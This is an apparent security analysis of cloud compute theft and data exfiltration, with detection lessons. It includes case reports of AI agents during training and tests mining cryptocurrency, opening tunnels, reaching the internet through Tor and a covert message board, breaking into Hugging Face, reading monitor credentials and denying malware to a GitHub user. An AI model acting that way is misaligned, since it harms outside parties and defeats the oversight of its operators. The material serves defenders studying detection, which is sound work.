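No threshold on spending or volume would have caught this, but the sign-in itself was suspicious because a web server has no reason to log in to AWS's website through a browser. The sender's software supplies the browser name and can supply a false one, so the network address, which is harder to fake, is stronger evidence. AWS also says the change of region was almost certainly a deliberate attempt to avoid monitoring. That may be true, but the log records only the change, not the reason for it.

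Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, relied on the network address in two cases from 2022. In one, an intruder used the identity of a Google Cloud application from nine outside addresses, some of them exit points of the anonymity network Tor. The first machines launched 21 seconds after the first recorded command, and the intruder created more than 1,600, using a standard machine type with four GPUs attached. The stolen credential was a key rather than a short-lived token, but the same address check applies to any credential that only a machine should use.

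Legitimate activity can trigger this test. An engineer may copy a machine's credential to a laptop to track down a fault, or company traffic may leave through a shared gateway whose address doesn't match the machine's. A list of the company's own gateways prevents most of the false alarms from shared gateways. The test also misses an intruder who sends commands from the hijacked machine itself.

Session names are easier to read but also easier to fake, because whoever assumes a role usually chooses the name. The intruder in the Sysdig case chose "explore", "pwned" and "escalation", among others, but few intruders will choose names this obvious. Another session was called "claude-session", a name that an employee's AI coding assistant might also use. Session names are more useful for detection if a company's own programs name their sessions by a fixed pattern, such as a software build number,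 because any other name then stands out.

A chain of roles, in which a principal takes on one role only to reach another, is also an ambiguous sign. Companies with many cloud accounts use chains every day to get from a central login to the account where the work is done. Those chains tend to repeat, whereas the intruder in the Sysdig case tried one role after another, including roles that did not exist and accounts outside the victim's organisation. The failed attempts are better evidence than the chain, since a working pipeline is already set up with the roles it can use.

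Activity from a new location is a useful sign mainly when a principal normally works from few places. It helped AWS detect the mining campaign. The intruder in the Sysdig case kept changing IP addresses. Brucato and Clark list 18, of which 14 belonged to VPNs, services that hide a user's real address. Changing addresses defeats a rule that groups commands by address, but a single session that moves between many addresses within an hour is unusual, especially for a program that runs on one machine.

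An intruder may also have permission to issue credentials for other accounts. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes intruders who used this permission to create temporary credentials for more powerful service accounts, which are accounts that belong to programs. Later activity will appear under the more powerful account's name, so it is worth raising an alarm when a principal issues a credential it has never issued before.

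Extra login checks do not stop a thief who already holds a live session. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 set up a fake sign-up page for AI users, sent them to the real service to log in, and persuaded them to paste back data containing an active access token. The users had already entered their passwords and passed any second check themselves.

### Stolen access to hosted models

A thief can use an AI model, or sell its use to others, without renting a GPU. Cloud providers and AI companies run models on their own GPUs and charge customers by the token. Anyone with a customer's key can send prompts at that customer's expense, a practice that security researchers call LLMjacking. No machine launches in the customer's account, so the API log contains no RunInstances command and the GPU quota doesn't change.

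*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Cloud, 2026) describes cases from 2026 reported by Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, its incident-response business. Some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day, and some bills reached $1 million before the thieves lost access. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes one case in which a thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. That is at least 17 calls a second at about $2 each. To spend as much on GPU machines at the price in the Sysdig case, a thief would have to run roughly 3,800 of them for eight hours.

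The stolen access in that case went to Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google concluded that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. The trade is a few years old. In 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* estimated that it could cost a victim over $100,000 a day, and found that the buyers included people whom AI companies had banned and customers in countries under sanctions.

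*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several of the 2026 incidents the victims had never used the provider's AI models, so the thieves had to switch the service on first. This activation gives some warning before the large charges, and Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical incident. Like an alarm on GPU launches, an alarm on activation works well only at a company that doesn't normally use the service.

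An AI company can still look for calls to models that nobody there uses. The intruder in the Sysdig case made 13 calls to nine models from several developers, and accepted new terms of service to reach some of them. A researcher comparing models might do the same, but could explain why. The logs may not show whether the caller was a researcher or an intruder, because CloudTrail records calls but not prompts or answers. AWS customers have to turn on a separate log for those, and the intruder checked beforehand that this victim hadn't.

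Volume is the other obvious signal, but new products and overnight batch jobs cause sudden jumps too. Thieves can also spread their requests across accounts. One kept creating service accounts and deleting them soon after to get around each account's rate limit, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. The team therefore needs a total for the whole organisation, as it does when uploads are split among several destinations. The rapid creation and deletion of accounts is probably easier to notice than the requests.

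Google also recommends spending caps and a quota for each model. Like an upload limit, a spending cap reduces the loss even if nobody notices the theft, but it may also shut down a legitimate product when its use surges.

Google expects criminals to prioritize stolen model access over mining in future, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). If so, watching for GPU launches will catch a shrinking share of computing power theft. It will still be useful, because Google lists renting GPUs as one way these thieves make money. Some intruders may also run their own models on victims' machines. Google suspects that UNC6508, an espionage group with links to China, installed a freely downloadable model in cloud environments it had broken into, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. This would leave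 no calls to a hosted model, and no launch either if the victim's machines were already running.

### False accounts

In all of these thefts, the victim owns the account and can check its logs. When a thief instead opens a new account under a false name, the provider bears the loss, and only the provider sees the launches and the unpaid bill. A new account also has no past activity to use as a baseline.

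The best-documented example is Automated Libra, a South African group that mined cryptocurrency on free trials and on cloud accounts it never paid for. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* reports that the group created more than 130,000 accounts, over 100,000 of them at the hosting company Heroku. At the group's busiest, in November 2022, its software opened three to five accounts a minute on GitHub, a site for storing and testing code, and solved the picture puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups.

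Each account took very little. One of the largest unpaid balances that Unit 42 found was $190, although it suspected that others were much larger. A provider that looked at the accounts one by one would have seen thousands of small customers who tried the service and left. Together, the accounts were suspicious because they appeared so quickly, used fake or stolen payment cards, and ran near-identical jobs built from one template. Only a provider could compare accounts this way, and it could compare only its own, since Automated Libra spread them over several companies. The group also used ordinary processors, so the case is weaker evidence about GPUs, which providers ration more strictly.

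Charles Parks, a cryptocurrency promoter from Nebraska, obtained computing power by dealing with cloud providers' staff. A New York court sentenced him in August 2025 to a year and a day in prison for a fraud he carried out between January and August 2021. According to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, he took more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two large providers and used it to mine coins worth nearly $1 million, so a paying customer would have lost about $2.5 million on the same work.

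Parks registered many accounts under different names and companies, then persuaded the providers to raise his level of service. He told one of them that he was building an online training company, which did not exist, and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once. *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2024) adds that he got them to defer his bills, which removed the most obvious check on a customer who does not intend to pay.

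His request for more capacity, like a request for a higher quota, was a warning sign that came before most of the expense. The providers questioned him about his data usage and unpaid balances, but he talked his way past them. Fast-growing start-ups also ask for more machines, pay late and make ambitious claims about future users, so the providers needed proof that his students existed, which they did not have.

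## Case reports of AI agents that took compute or sent data out unasked

An AI agent can set off many of the same alarms as a thief while using only the access its operator gave it. In 2025 and 2026, three organisations published accounts of agents that misused such access during training or testing without being asked to. In each case, general security tools raised the alarms, since nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents' actions.

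### Mining during the training of ROME

ROME is an AI model built to work as a programming agent. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. During these attempts, ROME could run code in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces the model, reports that the developers met urgently early one morning because Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team took this for an ordinary security incident and suspected either misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic or an intruder. Both guesses were reasonable, because a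 firewall alert shows which server sent the traffic but not who or what on that server caused it.

The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs of those episodes, the agent had started the actions that produced the traffic, though they were neither part of its instructions nor needed for its tasks.

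The agent had opened a tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which would let a computer at that address send commands back in. It had also mined cryptocurrency on GPUs allocated to training. Like an insider who diverts running machines, it used machines that were already on, so there was no new launch to trigger an alarm. The team says the mining raised its operating costs, but that the first sign of trouble did not come from the training curves, the graphs that track a model's progress. A team that watched only those curves might not have noticed.

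As in the AWS mining campaign, mining traffic helped reveal the activity. If the agent had used the same GPUs to run a second AI model, the firewall would have had no mining traffic to flag.

The paper omits most of the details a defender would want, including the date of the incident and figures for GPU hours, money, traffic and the number of training runs affected. It also doesn't report how long the agent had been mining before the first alert, so outsiders can't judge how quickly the firewall detected it. The team later analysed its logs statistically and sorted the problems into three categories, but the paper gives no counts for them.

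The cause is also less certain than the team suggests. They describe the mining and the tunnel as "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but don't explain how mining could have improved the agent's score. Miners normally specify an account to receive the coins, and the team doesn't say whose it was. If the agent had installed a software package containing a criminal's hidden mining program, the alerts would have coincided with the agent's activity in the same way. The team's reading of the logs counts against this explanation, but the paper includes none of the commands, so outsiders can't check that reading.

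### Tor traffic at the UK AI Security Institute

The delay is clearer in a case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test, run 122 times, in which agents based on seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. To find out the most the models could do, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

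On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor. The staff running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines involved. The unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July.

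In the AISI case, the alert pointed to a machine used for testing, and staff had a transcript of everything the agent had done there, so they could trace the alert directly to the agent's commands. AISI doesn't report a mistaken first theory like the ROME team's.

Working out the full extent took days. *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells security tools for agents, reports that the transcripts came to more than 212,000 messages. That is about 1,700 per run. Using automated searches and expert review, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

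By these figures, Mythos 5 went outside its task in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The runs weren't independent, which weakens the gap as evidence that the models differ. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

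For three days, AISI's monitoring missed the agents' traffic to GitHub, email and a file-transfer service, all of which programmers use every day. Few organisations have a legitimate use for Tor, so a connection to it is much stronger evidence of misuse. If the agent had not used Tor, the monitoring might well have missed the whole episode. AISI's public summary doesn't state how much data left through Tor or what it contained. No agent attacked AISI's own systems, and AISI doesn't report losing any of its own data.

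A GitHub user may have noticed the agent before AISI did. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of the most serious run from AISI's technical report. The user publicly warned that the submitted code contained malware, and the agent replied with denials. This exchange took place during the run, so AISI had probably not yet stopped the agent when the warning appeared.

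Willison was surprised that AISI had put no restrictions on the agents' internet connection. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and didn't review that decision quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system monitoring the agents as they worked. According to Pignati, AISI considers such monitoring difficult in a hacking test because the permitted actions also look like attacks.

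A baseline of normal behaviour would be of little use in such a test, but a list of allowed destinations would have separated most of the unsanctioned attacks from the permitted ones. The unsanctioned attacks were aimed at real people and projects rather than at the simulated network. AISI is now adding finer controls on internet access and live monitoring that can block an action. It has also searched about 40,000 earlier runs for similar behaviour.

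### OpenAI's missed warnings

In the longest case, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had cut their machines off from the internet, apart from an internal server that supplied software packages. The agents misused this server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. They then looked for the answers to the test and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026.

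OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, from which the table below lists the occasions when its staff noticed something.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | Time since the activity began | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Two weeks after the first message | Not reported |
| 27 June | A port sweep inside the research network | About a day after agents took control of the package server | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
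| 5 July | An outage of the package server | Nine days after agents took control of it | Staff rebuilt the server; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related commands | Eleven days after agents regained internet access | Staff stopped the tests |

On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a port sweep set off an alert. In a port sweep, a machine tries to connect to many others to see which ones respond. The responders correctly identified the cause and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board. But the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. Perhaps they dismissed a real warning because a port sweep seemed normal in a test of hacking skills.

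The agents then used the package server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Staff who investigated the next day found an unauthorised user and other signs that somebody had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. The company also reported the flaw to the server's developer.

The response dealt thoroughly with the compromised server but not with the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not yet know about the message board or its significance, although the responders on 27 June had already found it. Tests resumed on 7 July, and an agent reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

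OpenAI's report mentions no alarm during the breach. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an intruder had been in its systems. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related commands from roles associated with the package server, and this alert ended the tests. A package server distributes software, which rarely requires looking up who has access to what.

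Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also gained administrator control of a computing cluster. AISI stopped its runs in less than an hour, but its staff had an easier problem because the alert pointed them to a test machine.

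The activity on 19 July was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI linked its agents to that attack on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI even without the activity on 19 July.

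Three outside researchers checked part of this account during a six-day review at OpenAI's offices, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, who proposed the upload limits described earlier, works for Redwood Research. Their review covered 26 June to 13 July, so the account of the later alert and the response to it relies on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

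Summarizing the review in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July, each in a separate sandbox. Because the activity was spread across so many sandboxes, comparing each one with its own baseline might have shown very little. The package server was a better place to look because the agents' messages and much of their outside traffic went through it.

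### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) attributes the detection to an automated system that collects security signals and uses a language model to sort them. Several signals together revealed the compromise. The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alarm.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises a more detailed and less flattering timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. Several of the company's security tools had produced signals during the attack, but the company hadn't raised their severity or connected them in time. The two accounts are compatible if the system connected the signals only after the agents had done most of their work.

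The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July. The last recorded action came at 14:14 that day, about 58 hours after the first extraction. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected how it had described the attack's length. The whole recorded campaign lasted about four and a half days, but it began on outside systems, where Hugging Face's tools could not have detected it.

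The weekend probably slowed the response. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. If a team leaves such alerts until Monday, the agent can keep working over the weekend.

Hugging Face correctly believed that autonomous agents were behind the intrusion, but at first it thought an outside attacker was using them, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It didn't know who was running the agents or which model they used, though it said the model could be a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one. Investigators could hardly have determined from the behaviour alone whether the agents belonged to a criminal or had escaped from another company's test.

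Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, 44 per cent of them from 11 July. Staff could not practically have reconstructed so many by hand, so they used a language model. The commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack commands, so staff ran an open model on the company's own machines. Hugging Face says this reduced days of work to hours. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded the rest.

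### How much data the agents took

OpenAI gives sizes for only two of the stolen files. On 12 July an agent downloaded a private 16-megabyte archive of test material, encrypted it and uploaded it to a public dataset on Hugging Face. Later that day an agent downloaded a private 731-megabyte file to a machine at Modal, a cloud computing company. Within hours an agent also copied that file into OpenAI's research environment.

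At 100 megabits per second, the smaller file takes just over a second to send and the larger one takes about a minute. Neither file would have set off the hourly alarm or the running-total alarm described earlier. The larger one would have raised the running total by 0.23 GB, far below the alarm level of 100 GB.

The direction of the traffic would also have made the transfer hard for an egress alarm to detect. The 731-megabyte file entered OpenAI's network as a download. The data was leaving Hugging Face, but Hugging Face routinely sends large files to outside users. The agents also passed data and commands through public services, including file-sharing sites and Hugging Face's own datasets. noze points out that alarms based on a site's reputation don't go off for such services because they have excellent reputations.

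Besides these two files, the agents downloaded four private code repositories, and OpenAI's timeline lists a "large-scale exfiltration" from Hugging Face's cloud storage on 13 July without giving its size. Hugging Face used flow logs to rule out bulk copying from an internal database that the agents had read. Flow logs are much less useful for ruling out the theft of a few passwords. In this case, stolen passwords and keys did more harm than the large files because the agents used them to get into further systems.

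### OpenAI's estimate for monitors that read reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. Before the incident, OpenAI ran these checks on some internal agents, mainly those writing code, but much less on research tests such as ExploitGym. It has since extended them, and estimates that its present system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

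This is OpenAI's own retrospective estimate for an incident it had already studied in detail. The company acknowledges that hindsight has made this kind of behaviour easier to find in old records. It also doesn't report how many false alarms the system raises, which matters a great deal for a company that runs millions of agent sessions, as Anthropic found when monitoring its coding agents.

There is reason to think the approach would have worked here. OpenAI found that the models' reasoning was very explicit when they tried to deceive the test's grading software. The models sometimes tried to alter their own records, but none of the attempts OpenAI found changed the logs that its monitors use. A monitor of this kind also has access to the agent's purpose, which flow logs and API logs don't record. It would be less useful with a model that reasoned less openly.

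Paging staff earlier would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test. On 27 June, staff had an alert, the correct explanation and two weeks to act, but the test continued. OpenAI's new response procedure may therefore matter more than the monitor. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

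Under this rule, the on-call staff would have had to show that the port sweep was harmless before letting the test continue. The rule would also interrupt research, and how much depends on the rate of false alarms, which has not been published.

### Computing power the agents obtained

The OpenAI agents also obtained machines that nobody had assigned to them. On 26 May, agents set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service, using access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They deployed it 45 minutes after their first recorded change to a Hugging Face user's files, and it was working four minutes later.

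In July the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. noze reports that they kept self-restarting programs running on 11 of the underlying machines. At OpenAI, responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had started.

These counts don't give a success rate. The test measured hacking skill, so nobody asked the agents to get computing power or recorded how often they tried and failed. OpenAI's report doesn't describe any agent opening a cloud account, paying for a machine or renting a GPU. The agents got computing power by breaking into systems or using other people's credentials, so an alarm on new GPU launches would not have caught them.

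## Case reports of large data thefts from cloud systems

OpenAI published the sizes of two stolen files, which totaled less than a gigabyte. Thefts from cloud systems are sometimes far larger, which should make them easier for network alarms to detect. Few public accounts include the amount of data taken, though. The best exception is a theft from the European Commission in March 2026.

### 91.7 gigabytes from the European Commission

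The Commission hosts its public websites on AWS. According to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, the thief got in through Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. Criminals had tampered with a version of Trivy, and the Commission received it as a normal software update. On 19 March the thief used the tampered version to steal an AWS access key with rights over other Commission accounts.

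The same day, the intruder ran TruffleHog, a program that searches for keys and passwords. TruffleHog tests an AWS key by calling the AWS service that issues short-lived credentials. The intruder also added a new access key to an existing user and then explored the account.

On 24 March the Commission's security centre received alerts of possible misuse of AWS commands, a possible account compromise and an unusual volume of network traffic. Staff disabled the keys the next day. On 28 March the extortion group ShinyHunters published the stolen data, which came to about 91.7 GB compressed and 340 GB uncompressed. It included names, email addresses and 51,992 files related to outgoing emails. Those files, which may contain messages from members of the public, took up 2.22 GB, less than 1 per cent of the total.

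CERT-EU doesn't report where the data went, when the transfer began or how long it took. The alerts came five days after the key was stolen, but the delay after the first transfer may have been much shorter. It is also unclear whether the thief compressed the data before or after sending it. The running-total alarm described earlier, which goes off at about 100 GB, would have caught an uncompressed upload of 340 GB to a single unfamiliar destination but missed a compressed one of 91.7 GB.

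The earliest traces were TruffleHog's calls and the new key. CERT-EU advises other organisations to search their CloudTrail logs for both. Either can come from routine work, because security teams run TruffleHog to find their own exposed keys, and engineers add a new key to an existing user when they replace an old one. It would be harder to explain both appearing on the same day if nobody had planned either.

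### Data stolen from other companies' servers

In August 2025 thieves copied data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, a service where businesses keep customer records. They used OAuth tokens stolen from Salesloft, which makes Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites. The tokens let one program act inside another without a password, and customers had used them to connect Drift to Salesforce. The thefts began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. Google's threat researchers described them in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

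The thieves took records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, according to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025). They wanted the AWS keys and other credentials in these records. Google described the volume as large but gave no total in bytes. The volume may not matter much, because an AWS key of a few dozen characters can open an account holding terabytes.

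Salesforce stores these records on its own systems, so the data could reach the thieves without crossing the victims' networks. Even perfect monitoring of a victim's own egress would have missed the theft, and the evidence was in Salesforce's logs. Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025) describes systematic database queries made with the stolen tokens. OffSeq's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* reproduces the published indicators of compromise, including the network addresses involved and the querying software's user-agent strings, such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0".

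Drift also queries Salesforce in normal use, so a query made with its token isn't suspicious in itself. The source IP address is better evidence, as it is for machine credentials, because a connected product normally sends its queries from its maker's servers.

Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue, 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last. It asked customers to renew the connection but didn't disclose in its notice that tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). Customers learned that from Google on 26 August. Two days later, Google warned that the thieves had also compromised tokens for other products connected to Drift. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, adds that the intruders had been in Salesloft's development platform between March and June. By August,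 the first traces were therefore months old, and the 700 customers couldn't inspect the system that held them.

Thieves had exploited a similar weakness in 2024, when they stole data from about 165 customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data in the cloud. The thieves logged in with passwords that malicious software had collected from computers outside Snowflake, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*. This Week Health's *UNC5537 Targets Snowflake Customer Instances for Data Theft and Extortion* reports that the accounts had no second login check and that some passwords hadn't changed in years. The first known victim learned of its loss from outsiders, after somebody traced stolen records back to its database in April 2024, according to Candid.Technology's *UNC5537 targets Snowflake customer databases in extensive data theft*.

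### An extortion group in Azure

Microsoft (2025) describes a case in which the intruders left many traces before they copied anything. Storm-0501, a group that steals data and demands a ransom, attacked a large company with several subsidiaries. The group already controlled part of the company's office network when it tried to sign in to the cloud as several administrators. A second login check stopped each attempt.

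The group then found an administrator account that belonged to a program and had no multifactor authentication set up. It reset the account's password and registered its own second factor. After failing to sign in from several of the company's machines, it found one that the login rules allowed and signed in to Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

Once inside, the group made the company's login system trust an outside login system that the group controlled, which let it sign in as almost any user. It made itself owner of all the Azure subscriptions it could reach, opened private storage to the internet and obtained the storage keys. It then copied the data to its own infrastructure using AzCopy, Microsoft's standard tool for moving files in and out of Azure storage. Afterwards it deleted as much of the original data as it could and sent a ransom demand through Microsoft Teams.

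Microsoft doesn't report how much data the attacker took, how long the transfer lasted, or when the victim noticed the theft. The victim would have learned of it from the ransom demand at the latest.

Some of the earlier traces are routine. Employees forget passwords and buy new phones, so password resets and new second-factor registrations happen every day. An administrator account that belongs to a program should rarely need either. Few companies start to trust a new outside login system except after a merger or a planned change of supplier. Opening private storage to the internet deserves an alarm whoever does it, as does exposing a notebook server, as in the Sysdig case.

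Microsoft, which sells host sensors, puts much of the blame on their absence from parts of the victim's network. The missing sensors would have helped with the early stages, but the steps in Azure were commands to the cloud provider, and a defender can find those without a host sensor.

### A thousand files in a personal Google account

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who wrote software for the company's AI data centres, did not need stolen credentials because he had permission to read the documents he took. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer.

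In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that he meant to benefit the Chinese government (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). On 1 September he was sentenced to one year less a day in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

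Prosecutors measured the theft in files and pages. The evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Even at a generous 5 megabytes per file, 1,000 files would total 5 gigabytes, or about 15 megabytes a day over 346 days. A volume alarm sensitive enough to catch that would produce more false alarms than an AI company could tolerate.

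Google also monitored certain transfers, logged employees' uploads to file-storage services and had an alarm for logins that didn't match the location of an employee's badge. Ding changed the format of the documents before he uploaded them. The US Department of Justice alleged in its first announcement of the charges, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, that this got them past Google's data loss prevention systems, which look for confidential material in outgoing data.

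On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed within six days. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier files.

Google learned that Ding had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Staff then searched the history of his network activity and, on or about 29 December, found the uploads, 19 months after the first and nearly eight months after the last. They also checked video of the building's entrance and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge on days when Ding was in China.

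The Next Web credits Google with detecting the theft, which is fair for the December upload, but Google found the other 1,000 files only after news from outside. The evidence was already in Google's logs on 8 December, and a search that day would presumably have found it. The delay mattered because Ding copied the stolen files to his own computer after the interview, less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December.

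### Comparing volume, destination and first trace

| Theft | Amount | Duration | Destination | Credential | Who noticed, and how late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2026 | 91.7 GB compressed, 340 GB uncompressed | Not reported | Not reported | Stolen AWS access key | The Commission, 5 days after the theft of the key |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | No total in bytes | At least 10 days | Outside addresses; final storage place unclear | Stolen OAuth tokens | Salesloft, about 12 days after the first theft |
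| Storm-0501, 2025 report | Not reported | Not reported | The group's own infrastructure | Administrator account, then storage keys | Not reported |
| Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | Over 1,000 files | 346 days | Personal Google Cloud account | His own work login | Google, 19 months after the first upload |

Only the Commission's case has a published size, and its duration and destination are unpublished. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a transfer rate for any of the four thefts or properly test a proposed alarm threshold against them.

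Ding's case is the only one of the four in which the data certainly went to a mainstream cloud service. Storm-0501's infrastructure was probably unfamiliar to the victim, but Microsoft doesn't say who hosted it, and since the group used AzCopy, it could have been another Azure account. The other two cases can't be classified with confidence, and four cases are too few to estimate how often thieves use mainstream services. But they show that a list of trusted services is a poor defence, especially at Google, where traffic to Google Cloud would almost certainly look familiar. The OpenAI agents also moved their small files through well-known services. To catch such transfers, a company has to know who owns the receiving account, which flow logs don't record.

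Sustained transfer is an equally uncertain sign of theft. Ding's uploads went on for almost a year, but they were small and intermittent. The Drift thefts lasted at least ten days across hundreds of victims, but the theft from any one victim may have been much shorter.

Flow logs also miss data that a cloud service sends straight to the thief, as happened in the Drift and Snowflake thefts and probably in Storm-0501's. Alarms on the victim's own machines and office network don't cover that route either. The volume of stolen data would appear, if anywhere, in the service's log of who read which data, and AWS doesn't keep that log by default.

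Data volume helped detect only one of these thefts, the Commission's, where two other kinds of alert came the same day. CERT-EU doesn't say which alert came first. Unusual commands appeared there five days before the alerts, and in Storm-0501's attack, unusual logins and changes to permissions came before any data was transferred. In the Drift thefts, the attackers took the data through the strange queries themselves, so an alarm on those queries could have limited the loss but not prevented it. Ding's case involved no strange login or large volume of data, and the best trace was the ownership of the account that received the files.

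This favours alarms on logins and commands, with volume alarms as a backup. But investigators picked out the suspicious commands after they knew how each case ended. Like the accounts of GPU theft, these accounts also don't show how often the same commands appear in legitimate work.

### Why published cases are a biased sample

Thieves who want attention or money may publicise their own thefts. ShinyHunters put the Commission's files online a day after the Commission announced the breach. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* reports that the Snowflake thieves offered data for sale and that the victims included Santander and Ticketmaster. In August 2026 a thief claimed to have taken millions of records from the Azure accounts of McDonald's, Vodafone and other large companies (Arghire, 2026, *Fortune 500 Companies Hit in Azure Data Theft Campaign*).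 A spy or competitor who wants to use the data quietly has no reason to publicise the theft.

Uneven disclosure can greatly distort the published record. Suppose that extortionists and spies each commit 50 thefts in a year, and that 40 of the extortionists' thefts become public but only 5 of the spies' do. A researcher who collects the public cases will find that extortionists committed 89 per cent of them, although the true share is half. If spies also take less data at a time, the researcher will overestimate the typical size of a theft and put too much trust in alarms based on data volume.

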